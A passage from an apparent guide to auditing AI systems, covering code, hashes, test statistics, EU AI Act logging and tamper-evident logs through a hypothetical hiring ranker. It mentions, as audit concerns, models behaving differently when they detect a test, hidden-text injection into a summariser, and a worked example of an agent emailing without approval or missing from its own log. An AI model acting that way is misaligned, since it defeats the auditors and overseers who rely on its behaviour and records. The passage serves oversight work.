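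| Training code | What the model learns to predict, and from which inputs | Whether ethnic origin is an input |
| Evaluation scripts | How the developer calculated a reported figure | What counts as agreement with the employer |
| Deployment scripts | Which files go to customers, and which checks run first | Whether a failed fairness test stops a release |
| System prompts (standing instructions to a language model) | What the developer told the model to do | Whether a model that summarises applications has instructions to leave out age |
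| Access settings | Who can view or change the system | Whether sales staff can move the cut-off |
| Tool permissions | Which actions the system can take by itself | Whether it can send rejection emails |
| Version history | Who changed what, and when | When the cut-off changed |
| Model weights (the parameters) | Whether two copies of a model are the same | Whether employers use the model that the developer tested |

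The claim listed for the weights is modest because little else can be learned from them. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) compiled a similar catalogue in *FALC* for investigators of crimes that involve AI. They judge that established forensic methods can reveal whether someone replaced a model during deployment, but that working out a model's purpose and capabilities from the model itself would require new methods. They therefore advise investigators to start with ordinary documents and version histories, and often to treat the model as a last resort.

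### Reading the script

The auditor opens the data-preparation script and finds a function called "drop_incomplete". It deletes any application in which the employer field is blank for longer than a limit, which a configuration file sets at six months. This removes applications from people who spent a year looking after a child, were ill or could not find work, as well as the half-finished forms that the function's name suggests.

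According to the version history, an engineer added the function with the note "remove unfinished forms". The developer probably excluded people by mistake. That would also explain why the datasheet omits the step, since its author may not have known what the function did.

### Running it again

The auditor can't tell from reading the script how many people it affects. Running it on all 200,000 applications leaves 171,000, so it removes 29,000. Suppose women sent half of the applications and 20,000 of those removed. In that case, the developer trained version 3.2 without 20 per cent of the women's applications and 9 per cent of the men's.

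Next, the auditor runs the evaluation script on the 4,000 test applications. Version 3.2 again agrees with the employer on 3,440 of them, so the 86 per cent on the model card is correct. But the developer prepared the test applications with the same script, and none of them has a long gap in employment. In live use, the system ranks everyone who applies, so the auditor still needs a separate test to find out whether it ranks people with long gaps low or much like everyone else.

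### Matching the reviewed version to the one in use

So far, the auditor has examined only the files the developer handed over, and employers could be using different ones. Auditors usually check this by comparing the cryptographic hashes of the employers' files with those listed in the datasheet and model card. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

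The auditor calculates a hash of the weights file that produced the 86 per cent and another of the file on an employer's server. If the two match, the employer has the model that the auditor tested. The auditor should calculate both hashes, or at least watch it being done, because a hash that the developer sends by email is still an unverified claim. A more ambitious option is hardware attestation, which Brundage and colleagues define as cryptographically signed evidence from hardware components about their identity, configuration and operating state.

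The hashes may differ for an innocent reason. Developers often compress a model before deployment or rewrite parts of the software in another programming language, and either changes the hash. Staeves and colleagues note that such rewrites can introduce errors or even backdoors, so the auditor should verify the explanation. One way is to compress the reviewed weights with the developer's deployment script and compare the result with the employer's file.

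A matching hash also doesn't show that the script the auditor read produced the data used to train these weights. Retraining would rarely settle this, because training usually involves random choices that would make the new weights differ slightly from the old ones. The auditor needs a record from the original training run that contains the script's hash, and the value of that record depends on who could have changed it.

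### Is source code necessary or sufficient?

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair. Transparency campaigners have often asked for the code on the assumption that an expert who reads it will know how the system behaves.

They argue that source code is not sufficient evidence, first because readers miss many faults. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in widely used internet software, was an ordinary programming mistake that went unnoticed for two years although anyone could read the code. Deliberate faults can be harder to find, and an annual contest invites programmers to write code that looks harmless but, for instance, miscounts votes. A program's behaviour also depends on more than its own code. The same line can do different things with different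 versions of the other software it relies on, and some programs use the time of day to make random choices.

Code analysis also has a mathematical limit. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem does not prevent an auditor from establishing what one particular script does. Kroll and colleagues accept that testing can establish specific properties, especially if programmers have designed the software to be tested. They also recommend combining testing with reading the code. If the code shows that a program treats a class of inputs identically, one test can stand for the whole class.

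The more basic problem is that people can still doubt whether the operator used the disclosed rule in their own case. For example, a matching hash for the ranking model would not reveal a second program that later moves some applicants down the list.

Kroll and colleagues question whether disclosing the code is necessary, pointing to cryptographic methods that work while it stays secret. Before anyone applies, the developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to its ranking rule, which hides the rule but stops the developer from swapping it later. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could then prove that it applied this rule to a particular applicant without revealing anything else about the rule. These methods can show that everyone faced the same rule, which the paper calls procedural regularity, but not that the rule was a good one. They also work best if the developer builds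 them in from the start, so they help little with a system that employers already use.

Investigators have also reached conclusions about responsibility without publishing any code. Staeves and colleagues tested their catalogue on the public files of the US investigation into a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit a pedestrian. They found 30 items related to the AI system, mostly policies, procedures and other documents. None was source code or model weights, yet the investigators determined the responsibility of both the developer and the safety driver. The investigators may have seen more than they published, so the case only suggests that responsibility can be determined without code.

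The argument that source code is insufficient evidence is stronger for learned models. The ranking system's scoring code could be a few lines that load the weights, multiply them by numbers from the application and sort the results. This code could be identical in versions 3.1 and 3.2 even if they rank people very differently. Kroll and colleagues conclude that in such cases a reviewer learns the machine learning method from the code, but not the rule that emerged from the data.

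But people still write much of the code around a learned model, including the steps that choose its training data, select its inputs and apply the cut-off. The rule about employment gaps was in that code, and the auditor understood it within minutes. A cryptographic proof would have been a poor substitute for reading the code, because someone has to specify in advance what to prove, and nobody had thought to ask about employment gaps. Code is therefore good evidence of what the developer did to the data and the output, though it is weak evidence of how the model ranks people.

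In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replies to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools can't rule out discrimination either, because its causes often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code. If employers interviewed too few minority applicants in the past, version 3.2 could learn to do the same even if the script had no faults.

### The pymetrics audit

A published audit of a real hiring system shows how much auditors can establish with both code and data. pymetrics, an American start-up, sold employers a service in which job applicants played twelve short computer games and a model compared their play with that of the employer's best current staff. The company promised that each model met the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which the lowest group's pass rate must be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The ranking system would also meet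 it, because the minority's 26 per cent is about 87 per cent of the others' 30.

Wilson, Mislove and colleagues at Northeastern University examined this promise in summer 2020. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* reports that they received the source code, internal documentation and eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One notebook was a blank template. The other seven came from work for clients, and one of those included the data. The team did not tell pymetrics which tests it planned, and the company paid in full before seeing the findings.

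| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as documented? | Yes, for two gender groups and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use gender or ethnicity as inputs? | No, the code uses them only to test finished models |
| Can a client get a biased model through by supplying manipulated data? | The team tried and failed |
| Are there safeguards against staff errors? | Yes, a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist |
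| Does the preparation of the data distort the fairness test? | Not substantially |

Reading the code was not enough to reach the last answer. The code filled in missing game results with the median of all players, and Black players had more missing results than other groups. The team took 8,120 complete records, deleted some of the values and compared seven ways of filling them in again. The company's method performed worst. But when the team repeated the fairness test on data completed by better methods, the model still passed at both score thresholds that pymetrics used. An auditor would need the code to find this weakness and the repeated test to avoid overstating it.

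Every path through the notebook led to the fairness test, but a data scientist could train a model, skip the test and upload the model anyway. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson et al., 2021), a peer-reviewed account written jointly with the company, adds that the production system did not repeat the test. The promise therefore depended on staff following the procedure. The auditors thought the checklist and second review gave reasonable protection, but they could not confirm from the code that every model in use had passed the test.

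Wilson and colleagues also assumed in good faith that pymetrics had given them the code it really used. To support this assumption, they watched an employee train, test and release a model. That is fair evidence about one model on one day, but matching hashes could have covered every model in use. The agreed scope left out models customised for particular clients, intersectional groups such as Black women, and whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. The paper states these limits clearly, and the result does not show that the product was fair or useful in general.

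### What a system could do and what it did

Configuration files are easy to read, but auditors can conclude too much from them. Suppose the auditor finds a 48-hour timer for automatic rejections in the ranking system's settings. The setting proves that an applicant could be rejected without human review, but not that anyone was, since the recruiters may always have acted before the timer ran out. Staeves and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI systems that use tools. A tool's presence indicates what the system might have been able to do, while traces of its use, such as log entries, show what it did.

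A missing permission is stronger evidence. If the account the ranking system runs under had no permission to send email between January and June, the system almost certainly sent no rejections from it. The auditor has to confirm that the setting didn't change during that period and that no other program sent emails on the system's behalf.

System prompts are weaker evidence than permissions, because the software enforces a permission but nothing guarantees that a model will follow an instruction. If the developer adds a language model that summarises applications and instructs it never to mention age, its summaries may still mention it. An auditor should treat a prompt much like a written procedure and check a sample of the summaries.

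Settings also change more often than most other evidence. A configuration file copied in July contains July's cut-off, and the auditor needs the version history to learn that the developer raised it on 14 April. The version history may not include changes made on an administrator's screen. Engineers can also rewrite the history, so the auditor should compare it with an old backup or an employer's copy.

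Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend automated monitoring for configuration changes. For the ranking system, an employer could recalculate the configuration file's hash every night and alert the auditor if the hash changes. The auditor would then have to find out whether the new setting affects the conclusion, as a higher cut-off would, or changes only something like the colour of a button.

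## When do test results support a claim about quality or safety?

The auditor reran the evaluation script and confirmed the 86 per cent reported on the model card. Whether that figure supports the claim that the system is accurate still depends on what the developer tested, how, and how many times.

### From a vague claim to a test

Suppose the developer also advertises version 3.2 as "robust". Nobody can test that claim because it does not specify what the system withstands or how well. Owotogbe and colleagues show how to make such a claim testable, using an image classifier as an example. They replace "the classifier is robust" with the claim that it keeps a stated minimum accuracy when testers add a stated amount of Gaussian noise, a kind of random speckle, to the test images. The developer can make the claim about the ranking system testable in the same way.

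| Element | Image classifier | Ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A particular classifier | Version 3.2 with its current cut-off |
| Behaviour | Accuracy | Agreement with the employer's decision |
| Condition | Gaussian noise of a stated severity | One spelling mistake in every 50 words |
| Acceptance criterion | A stated minimum accuracy | At least 80 per cent on the 4,000 test applications |

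The claim almost fully determines the test. A program inserts the spelling mistakes, version 3.2 ranks the applications again, and the auditor counts the agreements. A fall to 77 per cent agreement would show that the claim is false, while a fall to 83 per cent would support it, though only for spelling mistakes.

The paper's full catalogue contains 44 requirements, 43 from a review of 74 studies and one from practitioners. Several of them apply to testing. Auditors should state which tool and settings the testers used, and check that the test data includes enough cases from every relevant group. They should find out whether a change that made the system more robust also made it less fair or less accurate. If the testers did less than they had planned because money or time ran short, the auditors should claim correspondingly less in their conclusion.

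Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to rate the 43 requirements from the literature, and 81 per cent of the ratings expressed agreement. The requirements therefore seem sensible to practitioners, but about four in five respondents had three years' experience or less in assessing robustness. The team has not yet evaluated how well the catalogue of requirements works in real audits.

### What must accompany a score

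A score on its own is hardly evidence of anything. An auditor needs eight further items to judge what it supports.

| Item | Why the auditor needs it | Entry for the ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A test designed for one claim may not bear on another | Version 3.2 agrees with employers about applicants for office jobs |
| Version | The result may not hold for other versions | 3.2, with fingerprints of the model and settings |
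| Test set and its origin | The result covers only people like those in the test | 4,000 applications, with employers and dates |
| Metric | The same outputs can produce a good figure or a bad one | Agreement with the employer's decision to interview |
| Pass mark, with its date | A developer could otherwise choose a mark it had already reached | At least 84 per cent, fixed in January |
| Uncertainty | The score would differ on another set of applications | Plus or minus 1.1 percentage points |
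| All runs, including failures | The developer could otherwise report only the best one | Every test of version 3.2 since January |
| Raw outputs | The auditor can recalculate the score and look for patterns in the errors | The rank of each of the 4,000 applicants |

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar advice to outside evaluators of language models. NAAIMES is an international network for AI measurement whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It says evaluators should keep the full logs of every run, together with the versions of the model and the test code and all relevant settings, and should label which runs were trials and which was final. NAAIMES also considers preregistration best practice, which means that evaluators write down their planned experiments and have them approved before they start work with the model.

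The ranking system shows why the failed runs matter. The February minutes record a gap of seven percentage points between the shortlisting rates of the minority group and everyone else, but the model card reports four. Suppose the true gap is seven points and the developer draws a fresh set of test applications each time, with 200 from the minority group. About a quarter of such tests would, by chance, show a gap within the five-point limit. A developer that ran five tests would have a better than three-in-four chance of getting at least one such result, and could report only that one on the card. The reported figure would be accurate, so a reader would need a list of all five tests to see the problem.

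Published results rarely include all the basic settings needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* covers about 100,000 results for 5,816 models, and 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark (a standard test) and metric lacked at least one of these settings. Where a developer and an outside party had reported on the same test, the outside party had reported 16.6 per cent of the settings and the developer none. An auditor should ask the developer for the missing settings before treating a result as unusable.

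### Eighty-six per cent compared with what?

NAAIMES points out that a business using AI in hiring may care most about recall, the share of strong candidates the system finds, or precision, the share of shortlisted candidates who are strong. Accuracy may not reveal either. Suppose employers interviewed 1,200 of the 4,000 test applicants, the same proportion as in the training data. Version 3.2 shortlisted 1,192 people, and its decisions matched the employers' on 3,440 applications, or 86 per cent. It must therefore have shortlisted 916 of the people the employers interviewed. It missed the other 284, nearly a quarter of the 1,200. An employer who worries about losing good applicants would find that more informative than the accuracy figure.

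A score also needs a baseline, the result of some trivial method on the same test. A program that rejected everyone would agree with the employers on the 2,800 applicants they did not interview, which gives it 70 per cent accuracy. Version 3.2 is much better at 86 per cent, but a reader who saw only that figure might imagine an advantage larger than 16 points.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate both problems with their own benchmark, CatchBench. It tests methods for spotting AI agents that have more privileges than their task needs, such as permission to email anyone when the job involves one recipient. The benchmark contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The researchers reran it with every software version fixed and got identical output.

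The metric is F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Both false alarms and misses lower it. The method under test combines five rules that cite guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation. It is compared with a baseline rule that flags every configuration.

| Source | Flag everything | Combined rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | 0.388 | 0.448 | +0.060 |
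| n8n | 0.154 | 0.411 | +0.257 |
| mcp | 0.654 | 0.644 | −0.010 |
| injecagent | 0.750 | 0.961 | +0.211 |
| sweagent | 0.574 | 0.570 | −0.004 |
| synthetic | 0.763 | 0.842 | +0.079 |
| All six pooled | 0.601 | 0.654 | +0.053 |

The pooled score of 0.654 combines scores that range from 0.411 to 0.961. Overall, the rules do only slightly better than flagging everything, and on two of the sources they do marginally worse.

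The baseline varies because the sources contain different shares of over-privileged agents. A rule that flags everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share s of configurations that are over-privileged, so its F1 is 2s/(1 + s). A baseline of 0.154 corresponds to a share of about 8 per cent, and one of 0.763 to about 62 per cent. A method can therefore appear to improve just because the test source contains a larger share of faults.

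Even the best result is doubtful, because on the source where the combined rules score 0.961, a rule that uses only the order in which a configuration lists its tools scores 1.000. That order has nothing to do with privilege, so the rule's perfect score reflects how the data was assembled. Zhao and colleagues conclude that none of these results shows whether the rules would find excess privilege in a new deployment. A buyer should ask for results by source, alongside a trivial baseline. For the ranking system, that means accuracy for each employer alongside the accuracy of rejecting everyone.

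### How large is the margin of error?

If the developer had tested version 3.2 on 4,000 other applications, the score would have come out slightly differently. The size of this variation is easy to estimate. Let p be the share of correct results and n the number of applications. The standard deviation of the individual results, each of which is either right or wrong, is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing it by √n gives the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true rate. About 95 per cent of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so:

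95 per cent margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 90 per cent on 4,000 applicants has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 4,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. At the same accuracy, the margin for the 200 minority applicants is about 4.2 points. It is about 4.5 times wider because the group is 20 times smaller and the margin grows with the square root of that ratio. To halve a margin, a tester needs four times as many applicants.

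Version 3.2 scored 86 per cent with a margin of error of 1.1 points, so its true accuracy is probably between 84.9 and 87.1 per cent. That whole range is above the pass mark of 84, so the test firmly supports the accuracy claim. If the pass mark were 85, the test would fall just short of firm support, because the lower end of the range would be below the mark.

The fairness claim is in much worse shape. It concerns the difference between two shortlisting rates, 26 per cent of 200 and 30 per cent of 3,800, and the uncertainty of both counts:

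margin of the gap = 1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 3,800) ≈ 6.3 points

The measured gap is four points, which is within the limit of five. Given the margin of error, however, the true gap could be as large as ten points, or the system could slightly favour the minority group. If the gap stayed at four, reducing the margin to one point would take about 15,500 applications from each group, and the training data probably contains only about 10,000 from the minority group. So the report firmly supports the accuracy claim but only weakly supports the fairness claim.

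The developer could object that the criterion mentions only "the 4,000 test applications", and on those the gap is exactly four. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, the performance on all questions of a similar kind. The criterion as written concerns benchmark accuracy, and version 3.2 meets it. An employer buying the system cares about generalized accuracy, because it will use the system on next year's applicants, so the wider margin applies. Two models can differ clearly on a benchmark's questions without differing clearly on similar questions in general, so a test report should state which kind of accuracy it estimates.

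Language models add another source of variation because they may answer the same question differently each time. According to NAAIMES, this can happen even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Evaluators should therefore ask the model each question several times. NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that separates the variation between questions from the language model's inconsistency on the same question. This method often gives narrower margins of error but depends on more assumptions about the data.

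The simple formula assumes that the test applications are like a random sample of the applications the claim covers. If 150 of the 200 minority applications came from one employer, the true margin of error for employers in general would be wider than the formula suggests. Formulas for sampling error also don't account for errors caused by a badly designed test.

### Deciding what to test

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is intended to help organisations design assessments. NIST published the draft, also known as AI 200-2, in August and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation builds its own assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", from Events and Tools. These produce data on what NIST calls Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

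*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. An employer considering the ranking system might first write down that it wants to lose fewer good applicants without treating any group worse. It would then choose measures, such as recall for each group, and build tests for them, perhaps by running the system on its own past applications and trying it for a month alongside its recruiters. After running the tests, it would work out what the results mean for the decision to buy, taking into account what it has not tested.

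NIST does not prescribe a standard set of tests. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, considers that a strength, because organisations easily become good at proving they completed an assessment without learning whether it covered the right risk. He reports that the draft discusses Goodhart's law (a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target) and recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including real-world tests. Zhao and colleagues quote the draft's warning that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". The employers' decisions to interview are such a proxy.

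Because the framework is flexible, two developers that both followed it may have measured quite different things, and a developer can design an assessment that it will pass. An auditor who receives a TEVV-Athlon should therefore read the statement of aims from the first stage, check that it was written before the results were produced, and compare it with the claim the developer now makes. If the developer set out to measure recall but reports only accuracy, the auditor should ask why the recall figures are missing.

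### When a good score misleads

The most familiar threat is leakage, which lets a system score well by remembering test items. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 test applications were also in the training data and version 3.2 got all of them right. It would then have got 3,040 of the other 3,600 right, so its accuracy on new applications would be 84.4 per cent instead of 86. Answers can also leak during the test. NAAIMES warns that models may search for benchmark answers online or find solution files left in the test environment, so it advises cutting off internet access unless the task needs it.

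A subtler form occurs when developers adjust the system while watching its test score. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. As a rule of thumb, it recommends using two to five items for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. The ranking system's developer may have chosen the cut-off by trying several values on the 4,000 test applications. If so, the developer needs to test the system on new applications to show that the shortlisting rates hold.

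Keeping the test secret protects against much of this. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. It begins with models that analyse images. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that participation is voluntary and that NIST has cautioned against reading too much into early results, since the programme still has few datasets and tasks. Secrecy removes one reason to distrust a score, but it does not widen the range of what the test covers.

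Weak elicitation can make a test understate what a model can do. Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities through better prompts, more time to reason or repeated attempts. Doing this poorly makes a system look worse than it is when the claim is that it can do something useful, but safer than it is when the claim is that it cannot do something harmful. Suppose the ranking system's developer adds a language model to summarise applications and claims that hidden text in a document cannot influence it. Three crude attempts that fail provide very little support for this claim.

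The number of attempts matters more than people tend to expect. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, someone who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to report how many attempts they allowed and how they combined the results, and suggests using worst-case figures to assess risk. It also notes that tests can underestimate a model's abilities because the model refuses a task it could perform, or because the company hosting it runs a compressed copy that performs worse. An auditor can find some of these problems by reading the transcripts of failed attempts. Even a long run of trials without a failure only limits the failure rate and doesn't rule out failures, so a report that no problems were found should include the number of trials.

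Tests can also differ too much from real use. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on safety testing in transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals, and argues that measures of AI systems must apply to real-world performance. NIST lists how far current tests achieve this among the open problems of AI measurement. The ranking system's test differs from real use because it includes nobody with a long gap in employment, and the margin of error does not reflect that omission.

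Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. The ranking model turns applications into scores and is unlikely to do this, but a language model can pick up cues such as an implausible name or a question in the style of a known benchmark. NAAIMES treats this as a threat to whether results carry over to real use, where such cues are unlikely. If a model mentions that it seems to be in a test, evaluators should report this with the score. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and how to measure that is still a research problem. Auditors can make the test inputs as realistic as possible and compare the results with the model's behaviour in live use. If the two differ, the score is a poor guide to how the model will behave for users.

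### Who runs the test?

Developers run most of the tests an auditor sees. They know the system well, have the most data, and can test at a scale that few auditors could afford. But they also choose the cases, the metric and when to stop testing. An auditor can partly correct for these choices by recalculating scores from the raw outputs and asking for the failed runs, but cannot change which applications the developer collected.

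In a witnessed test, the developer's staff run the test while the auditor watches. The auditor can check the model's fingerprint, confirm that nobody discards a bad result, and copy the outputs on the spot. This is good evidence that the reported result came from that version on that day. It doesn't show how often the developer rehearsed, but the auditor can make rehearsal much less useful by bringing test applications that the developer has never seen, which takes little more effort than watching.

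An auditor controls all of these choices when running their own test. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define the metrics and criteria, not just validate the ones a company has selected. But an outside auditor is less familiar with the system, so they may set it up badly or give up too early, and then report a weakness it doesn't have or miss one of its abilities. NAAIMES recommends comparing early results with those the developer reported, and investigating any large discrepancy before continuing.

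Such discrepancies are common. In *Evaluation Cards*, where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in about half of the cases. Different settings could explain many of these differences without any dishonesty, but a reader with a single score cannot tell how much it depends on the settings. In the same study, 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

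The developer's test of the ranking system is large enough for overall accuracy, so the auditor can recalculate that figure and spend the budget on the fairness claim. Collecting 2,000 new applications from the minority group and comparing them with the 3,800 others would reduce the margin of error on the gap from 6.3 points to about 2.4. A gap of two points would then give the claim solid support, but if the gap stayed at four, the auditor still could not tell whether version 3.2 stays within the limit for future applicants.

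## What can logs prove?

Tests show how version 3.2 behaved on applications that somebody selected. An auditor needs logs to find out what happened to real applicants between January and June. Logs are detailed and aren't written to impress a reader, but they show only the events that the software recorded, and the company under audit usually controls that software.

### Logs of development and logs of use

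Development logs record training runs, new versions and changes to the data. In its guidance on the AI Act, the appliedAI Institute recommends giving each dataset and training run a unique identifier so that someone can later reconstruct how a model was made. The auditor of the ranking system had read the data-preparation script but could not tell whether it had produced the data behind the current weights. A training log with fingerprints of the script, the data and the finished weights would link those weights to the data and script used to make them.

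Usage logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls, approvals and incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of AI agents to log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's written reasoning, including plans it rejected. The deploying organisation then adapts the logging to its setting and protects the logs. For the ranking system, a useful entry would contain the applicant's identifier, the system's version, the cut-off, the rank, the recruiter's decision, and the times of the review and the rejection email.

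The developer's training log and the recruiters' log are poor substitutes for each other. Even a perfect training log for version 3.2 contains nothing about recruiters, and the recruiters' log doesn't cover the 29,000 applications that the script removed.

### What the AI Act requires

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the full text of the Act's rule on automatic logging, which lists three purposes for the logs: to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to support the provider's monitoring after sale, and to help the organisations that use the system to monitor it. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

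The ranking system's developer therefore has to work out for itself which events to log. The appliedAI Institute suggests deriving them from the risk assessment and the intended purpose. An auditor can check the choice of events by comparing the risk register with the log. If the register lists "rejection without human review" as a risk but the software does not record reviews, the developer cannot monitor that risk.

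Two further articles require logs to be kept. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same minimum for deployers, here the employers. Both duties cover only logs under the party's control, and both apply unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

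A six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for an audit. If an employer deletes entries as soon as the minimum allows, an auditor who arrives in mid-September to check the claim about January to June will find nothing from before mid-March. The employer may not have broken any rule, although it should have kept the entries longer if the system's purpose called for it.

Article 26 may leave another gap because it covers only logs that the high-risk system itself generates. If recruiters click "reviewed" in separate recruitment software, a lawyer could argue that the click is not part of the ranking system's log. An employer that wants to be able to prove human review should specify the records and the retention period in its contract with the developer.

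### Two unfinished standards

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation for logging, and that the European prEN 18229-1 builds on it and links it to the AI Act. According to Zhao and colleagues' paper on auditable claims, ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage in September 2026, and the European draft was "under approval" on 29 September.

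The European draft went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry with a preview of the text, gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. The standard could be published sooner because, under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers would still gain the presumption of conformity only once the Commission had reviewed the standard and listed it in the Official Journal.

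The preview already contains ideas an auditor can use. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a missing review would qualify. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone could identify the harm and trace it to its cause. That could be much longer than six months if, for example, an applicant learns only a year later that an employer rejected nearly everyone over 50.

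### Occurrence, integrity and completeness

Suppose the log contains the entry "application 4417, reviewed by M. Keller, 12 March, 10:04". An auditor can doubt this record in three ways, and each needs its own check.

| Property | What it means | How it could fail | How the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The recorded event took place | Keller was on holiday and a colleague used the account | Starts from the entry and looks for traces elsewhere, such as sign-in records |
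| Integrity | Nobody has altered the entry since the software wrote it | An administrator changed 14 March to 12 March | Verifies hashes and signatures, or compares an old copy |
| Completeness | The log contains every event of this kind | The employer rejected application 4418 without leaving an entry | Starts from another record, such as sent emails, and looks for the entry |

Accountants have long distinguished occurrence from completeness. As Zhao and colleagues point out, they test completeness by starting from outside sources and tracing into the company's books. The ranking system's auditor did the same by sampling rejection emails instead of completed reviews.

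The draft standard prEN 18229-1 defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", but most software that advertises log integrity protects only against later changes. An auditor who reads that a log "has integrity" should ask which meaning the company intends.

### How hash chains and signatures work

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. The software calculates a hash of the first entry, then adds that hash to the second entry before hashing it, and so on. If H is the hash function and + means joining two pieces of text:

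h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2 + h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3 + h₂)

If someone changes the date in entry 2, the recalculated h₂ no longer matches the stored one. Replacing the stored h₂ only moves the mismatch to h₃. To hide the change, the person has to recalculate every hash from entry 2 to the end.

Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash in seconds, so a hash chain alone offers little protection against them. The employer could add a checkpoint by sending the latest hash each night to an outside party, which stores it with the date. Any change to the earlier entries would then produce a hash that differs from the stored one. Someone could still alter entries written after the last checkpoint, or delete them from the end of the log without breaking the chain.

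A digital signature shows who vouched for an entry. The signer uses a private key to calculate a code from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code was made from that text with that private key. The signature does not show that the entry is true, because a false entry can be signed and verified in the same way.

Neither hash chains nor signatures can reveal an event that the software never logged. Suppose an employer sends 500 rejections and the software logs only 497. All 497 signatures are valid, and the chain is unbroken because each hash depends only on entries that exist. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, states that completeness is not a goal. The log guarantees the integrity of the events that reach the recorder, but not that all events reach it.

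*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 omissions and 14 fabrications in a programming agent's own log while the agent was running. A hash chain over this log flagged none of the 28, while a log kept outside the agent flagged all of them. The study also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, rejects certain replies from the model, such as those that request several tool calls at once, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. This affected 19 of 28 runs in one set. Missing entries are weak evidence of dishonesty, since ordinary design choices also produce them.

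### The email that nobody approved

Zhao and colleagues show how these properties affect a claim with their example of the firm that says a person approves every external email. They invented the records for teaching. The firm's AI agent summarises documents and emails them, and the auditable claim covers only external emails sent in March with attachments. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve each of these emails before it is sent, through a grant, which is a permission that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash.

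The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server logs the grants it issues, and a mail gateway logs each delivery and calculates the attachment's hash. Every external email must pass through the gateway. The case has five states, each with different evidence.

| State | Evidence | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the configuration, which lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step | Nothing about what the agent sent in March |
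| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the approval came four seconds before delivery | This email met the policy |
| C | For another, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway logged the delivery, but the server's complete log contains no grant | This email broke the policy, so the claim is false |
| D | For a third, the agent's entry names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Nobody can tell whether this email met the policy |
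| E | The agent's signed and chained log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account | Someone or something sent an email that the log omits |

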